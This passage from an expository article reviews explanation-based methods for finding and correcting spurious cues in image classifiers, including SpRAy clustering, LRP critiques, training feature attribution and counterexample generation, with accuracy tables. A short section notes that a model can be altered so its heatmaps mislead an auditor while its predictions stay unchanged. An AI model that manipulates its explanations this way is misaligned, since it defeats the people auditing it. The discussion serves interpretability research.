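Delzer and Bender then corrected the networks twice, once with the true labels and once with those from SpRAy. Two of the correction methods don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using the same number of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly. The other two, from the Class Artifact Compensation family, use a concept activation vector either to project the cue out or to penalise sensitivity to it. The last column is for counterexample generation, which needs no group labels.

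The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups in percent, first with true labels and then with SpRAy labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
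| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

The correction gained an average of 10.6 points with true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy labels across these five datasets and the four methods that use group labels. The imperfect SpRAy labels therefore kept about three quarters of the benefit on these five datasets. The comparison excludes the other four dataset versions because SpRAy gave no adequate labels for them.

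Individual differences in the table are hard to interpret. On symmetric Squares, the SpRAy labels were wrong for only about three images in a thousand, yet the penalty scored 7 points higher with them than with the true labels. Much of this gap is probably due to chance in choosing the settings. Delzer and Bender kept the version of each network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images, where two of the groups had only two images each. Getting one more of these four images right raises the average by 12.5 points.

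Wrong labels on those few validation images can do more damage than wrong labels on training images. For symmetric Smiling, the penalty with SpRAy labels reached only 57.0%. One of the twenty best-ranked versions would have done about as well as the version trained with true labels, but a worse one was chosen because validation images were mislabelled.

DFR had almost no error to learn from, because most networks had already memorised the 32 images used for retraining. Delzer and Bender took these images from the original training data to keep the comparison fair, but DFR's developers recommend using separate images, so DFR probably did worse here than it would in normal use.

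### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

Even a correct heatmap may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue changed more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to the affected class. They counted a model as normal if this share was below 10% for every cue and class.

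They compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model by visual similarity. On images without the cue, similar heatmaps mean a user can't tell the faulty model from the normal one. On images with the cue, similar heatmaps mean a user may wrongly suspect the normal model. The four attribution methods they tested could show a visible cue that the user already suspected, but did worse when the cue was blur. The methods couldn't conclusively reveal an unknown cue, and sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

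In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible cues. No type of explanation helped the unwarned people recognise the faulty models. Among those who had been warned, only a method based on concept activation vectors helped, and only for visible cues.

This objection applies only in part to clustering. Clustering covers every image in the dataset, so it can group the images with the cue before anyone suspects that cue, as it did with the padded border of the aeroplane pictures. But it is open to the same false alarms. If a normal model's heatmaps highlight a conspicuous tag, those heatmaps will form a cluster too. Blur is also hard to detect by clustering pixel heatmaps, and a person still has to recognise what the images in a cluster share. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test clusters, so their study can't show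 how well people do this.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may work for unknown cues. It also compares explanations of models with and without a planted cue, using a measure that applies to every type of explanation.

### Heatmaps that ignore the last layers

Another objection is that the heatmaps may not describe the model at all. A sanity check proposed in 2018 replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer. This changes the predictions, so it should change the heatmaps too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several variants of LRP fail this check, as do most other methods that pass scores backwards by special rules.

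They trace the failure to variants that pass on only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a table $Z$ without negative numbers:

$$r_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_{\text{output}}$$

Multiplying many such tables makes all starting points lead to nearly the same result. Take two neurons in each layer and the same table every time:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

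Let (1, 0) stand for the output "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one layer the scores are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After two layers they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after five both are about (0.57, 0.43), so the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues observed this in VGG-16, where the explanations of one picture as a Persian cat and as a King Charles spaniel were almost identical.

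The basic LRP rule keeps negative contributions and doesn't have this problem, but its heatmaps are noisier. In networks with the usual kinds of layer, the rule is the same as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. LRP-αβ, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the network in the aeroplane case, still converges at its most common setting. With much larger parameter values, it stops converging but its heatmaps become noisy.

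Binder, Weber and colleagues, among them several developers of LRP, replied in 2023 that the sanity check is a poor test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged, and channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even after the weights above them change. Heatmaps should therefore stay somewhat similar. The group also showed that meaningless, noise-like heatmaps can easily pass the check. These objections weaken the check as a way of ranking methods, but they don't explain the matching heatmaps for the cat and the dog, which came from an unaltered network.

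*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such heatmaps as showing what information from the input the network uses, not as a score for each pixel. It also notes that methods of this type have detected spurious correlations.

This does limited damage to clustering because SpRAy compares heatmaps of different images within one class. Heatmaps that don't differ between cats and dogs may still differ between photographs with and without a tag. The clustering could still produce a false alarm by grouping images around a feature that the early layers detect but the last layers don't use. Stopping at a deeper layer should reduce this risk, since the scores then pass through fewer tables. Editing the image and measuring the output avoids it.

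### Models altered to mislead

Anders and colleagues mention work showing that someone can alter a model so that its heatmaps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. Clustering is fully vulnerable to this problem, because many misleading heatmaps can produce a misleading cluster or hide a real one.

This matters most when an auditor examines a model from a supplier who has a reason to make it look good. It matters less when developers examine their own networks, unless they trained them with a penalty on attributions. Such training can also change the heatmap more than the behaviour, and Anders and colleagues conclude that it is not guaranteed in general to correct the model.

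*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many failures of attribution come from choices that researchers don't state, such as the reference image, the way of altering the input or the rule for passing scores back. Stating these choices would make a result easier to check, but it wouldn't protect against a model built to deceive.

### Looking for the cue in the training images

A heatmap can't highlight a cue that is missing from the picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show this with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training photographs of sheep but not in the test photographs. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often labelled the test sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal that the missing square was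 the cause.

Their alternative goes back to the training images. For each image, they compute the gradient $g$ of the network's error with respect to its weights, which shows how training on that image would change the network. They then compare a test image with a training image:

$$S = \cos(g_{\text{test}},\, g_{\text{train}})$$

A training step that reduces the error on one image also reduces it on the other if $S$ is high, but increases it if $S$ is negative. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image shows which part of that image most affects $S$. For the sheep labelled "cow", the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the square stood out in their heatmaps.

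To test such heatmaps, Bacha and George kept only the top-scoring pixels of a CIFAR-10 training image, replaced the rest with the dataset average and trained the model on the result for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically significant.

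They also varied the share of training pictures of dogs that had a coloured patch, from none to all. As the share rose, the network labelled more patched ships "dog", and more of the top-scoring pixels in the training images lay inside the patch. This test used only five ship pictures for each share.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is somewhat unfair to dataset-wide analysis, because an analyst who computed ordinary heatmaps for all the training images would probably have seen the red square in many of them. Training feature attribution is more useful for tracing a known error to its source. It explains one test image at a time, so finding a pattern across a dataset would still require grouping the results.

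### Generating the missing images

Bender and colleagues propose to create the images that a biased dataset lacks. A generative model edits a photograph just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, either a person or a program, then judges whether the edit is relevant to the label.

Suppose a photograph shows a person who isn't smiling and has a faint watermark. If the person smiles in the changed copy, the classifier has responded to the right feature and the copy isn't needed. If the mouth is the same but the watermark is bolder, the copy is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". The training data previously had very few photographs of unsmiling people with a bold watermark. Once enough copies have been added, the watermark no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to learn something else when it is retrained.

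The method works even if a group has no images, whereas methods that use group labels need at least some examples. It can also handle cues that are hard to show with attribution, such as size and colour. For the follicles, the changed copies at first differed mainly in size, and after the correction they differed in the inner cells that define the growing stage.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, this approach had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. It was also the only method that clearly improved the results on asymmetric CelebA Blond, from 76.2% to 87.2%, while the best other method reached 78.6% even with the true labels. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper on the method, so this isn't an entirely independent confirmation.

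The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This is an advantage, though Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had one too, because they received perfect group labels. A developer with enough clean data to train such a teacher could use it as the classifier, so a human teacher is the more realistic case. On a version of Squares with a weaker correlation, a person's feedback also improved the classifier, though less than the network teacher's did. With random feedback, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images.

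The results depend heavily on the quality of the generated pictures. On symmetric Squares, two older generators left accuracy at 51.1%, while the one that Bender and colleagues chose raised it to 94.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, even that generator brought no improvement, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why, because only a pathologist can judge whether a changed tissue image is realistic.

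The share of changed copies that the teacher accepts, which Bender and colleagues call the feedback accuracy, also summarises the whole dataset without any clustering. If it is low, the classifier often changes its answer for the wrong reason, and the rejected copies show what that reason is. A high value is less conclusive, because some generators favour certain kinds of change and may never alter a cue that the classifier wrongly relies on.
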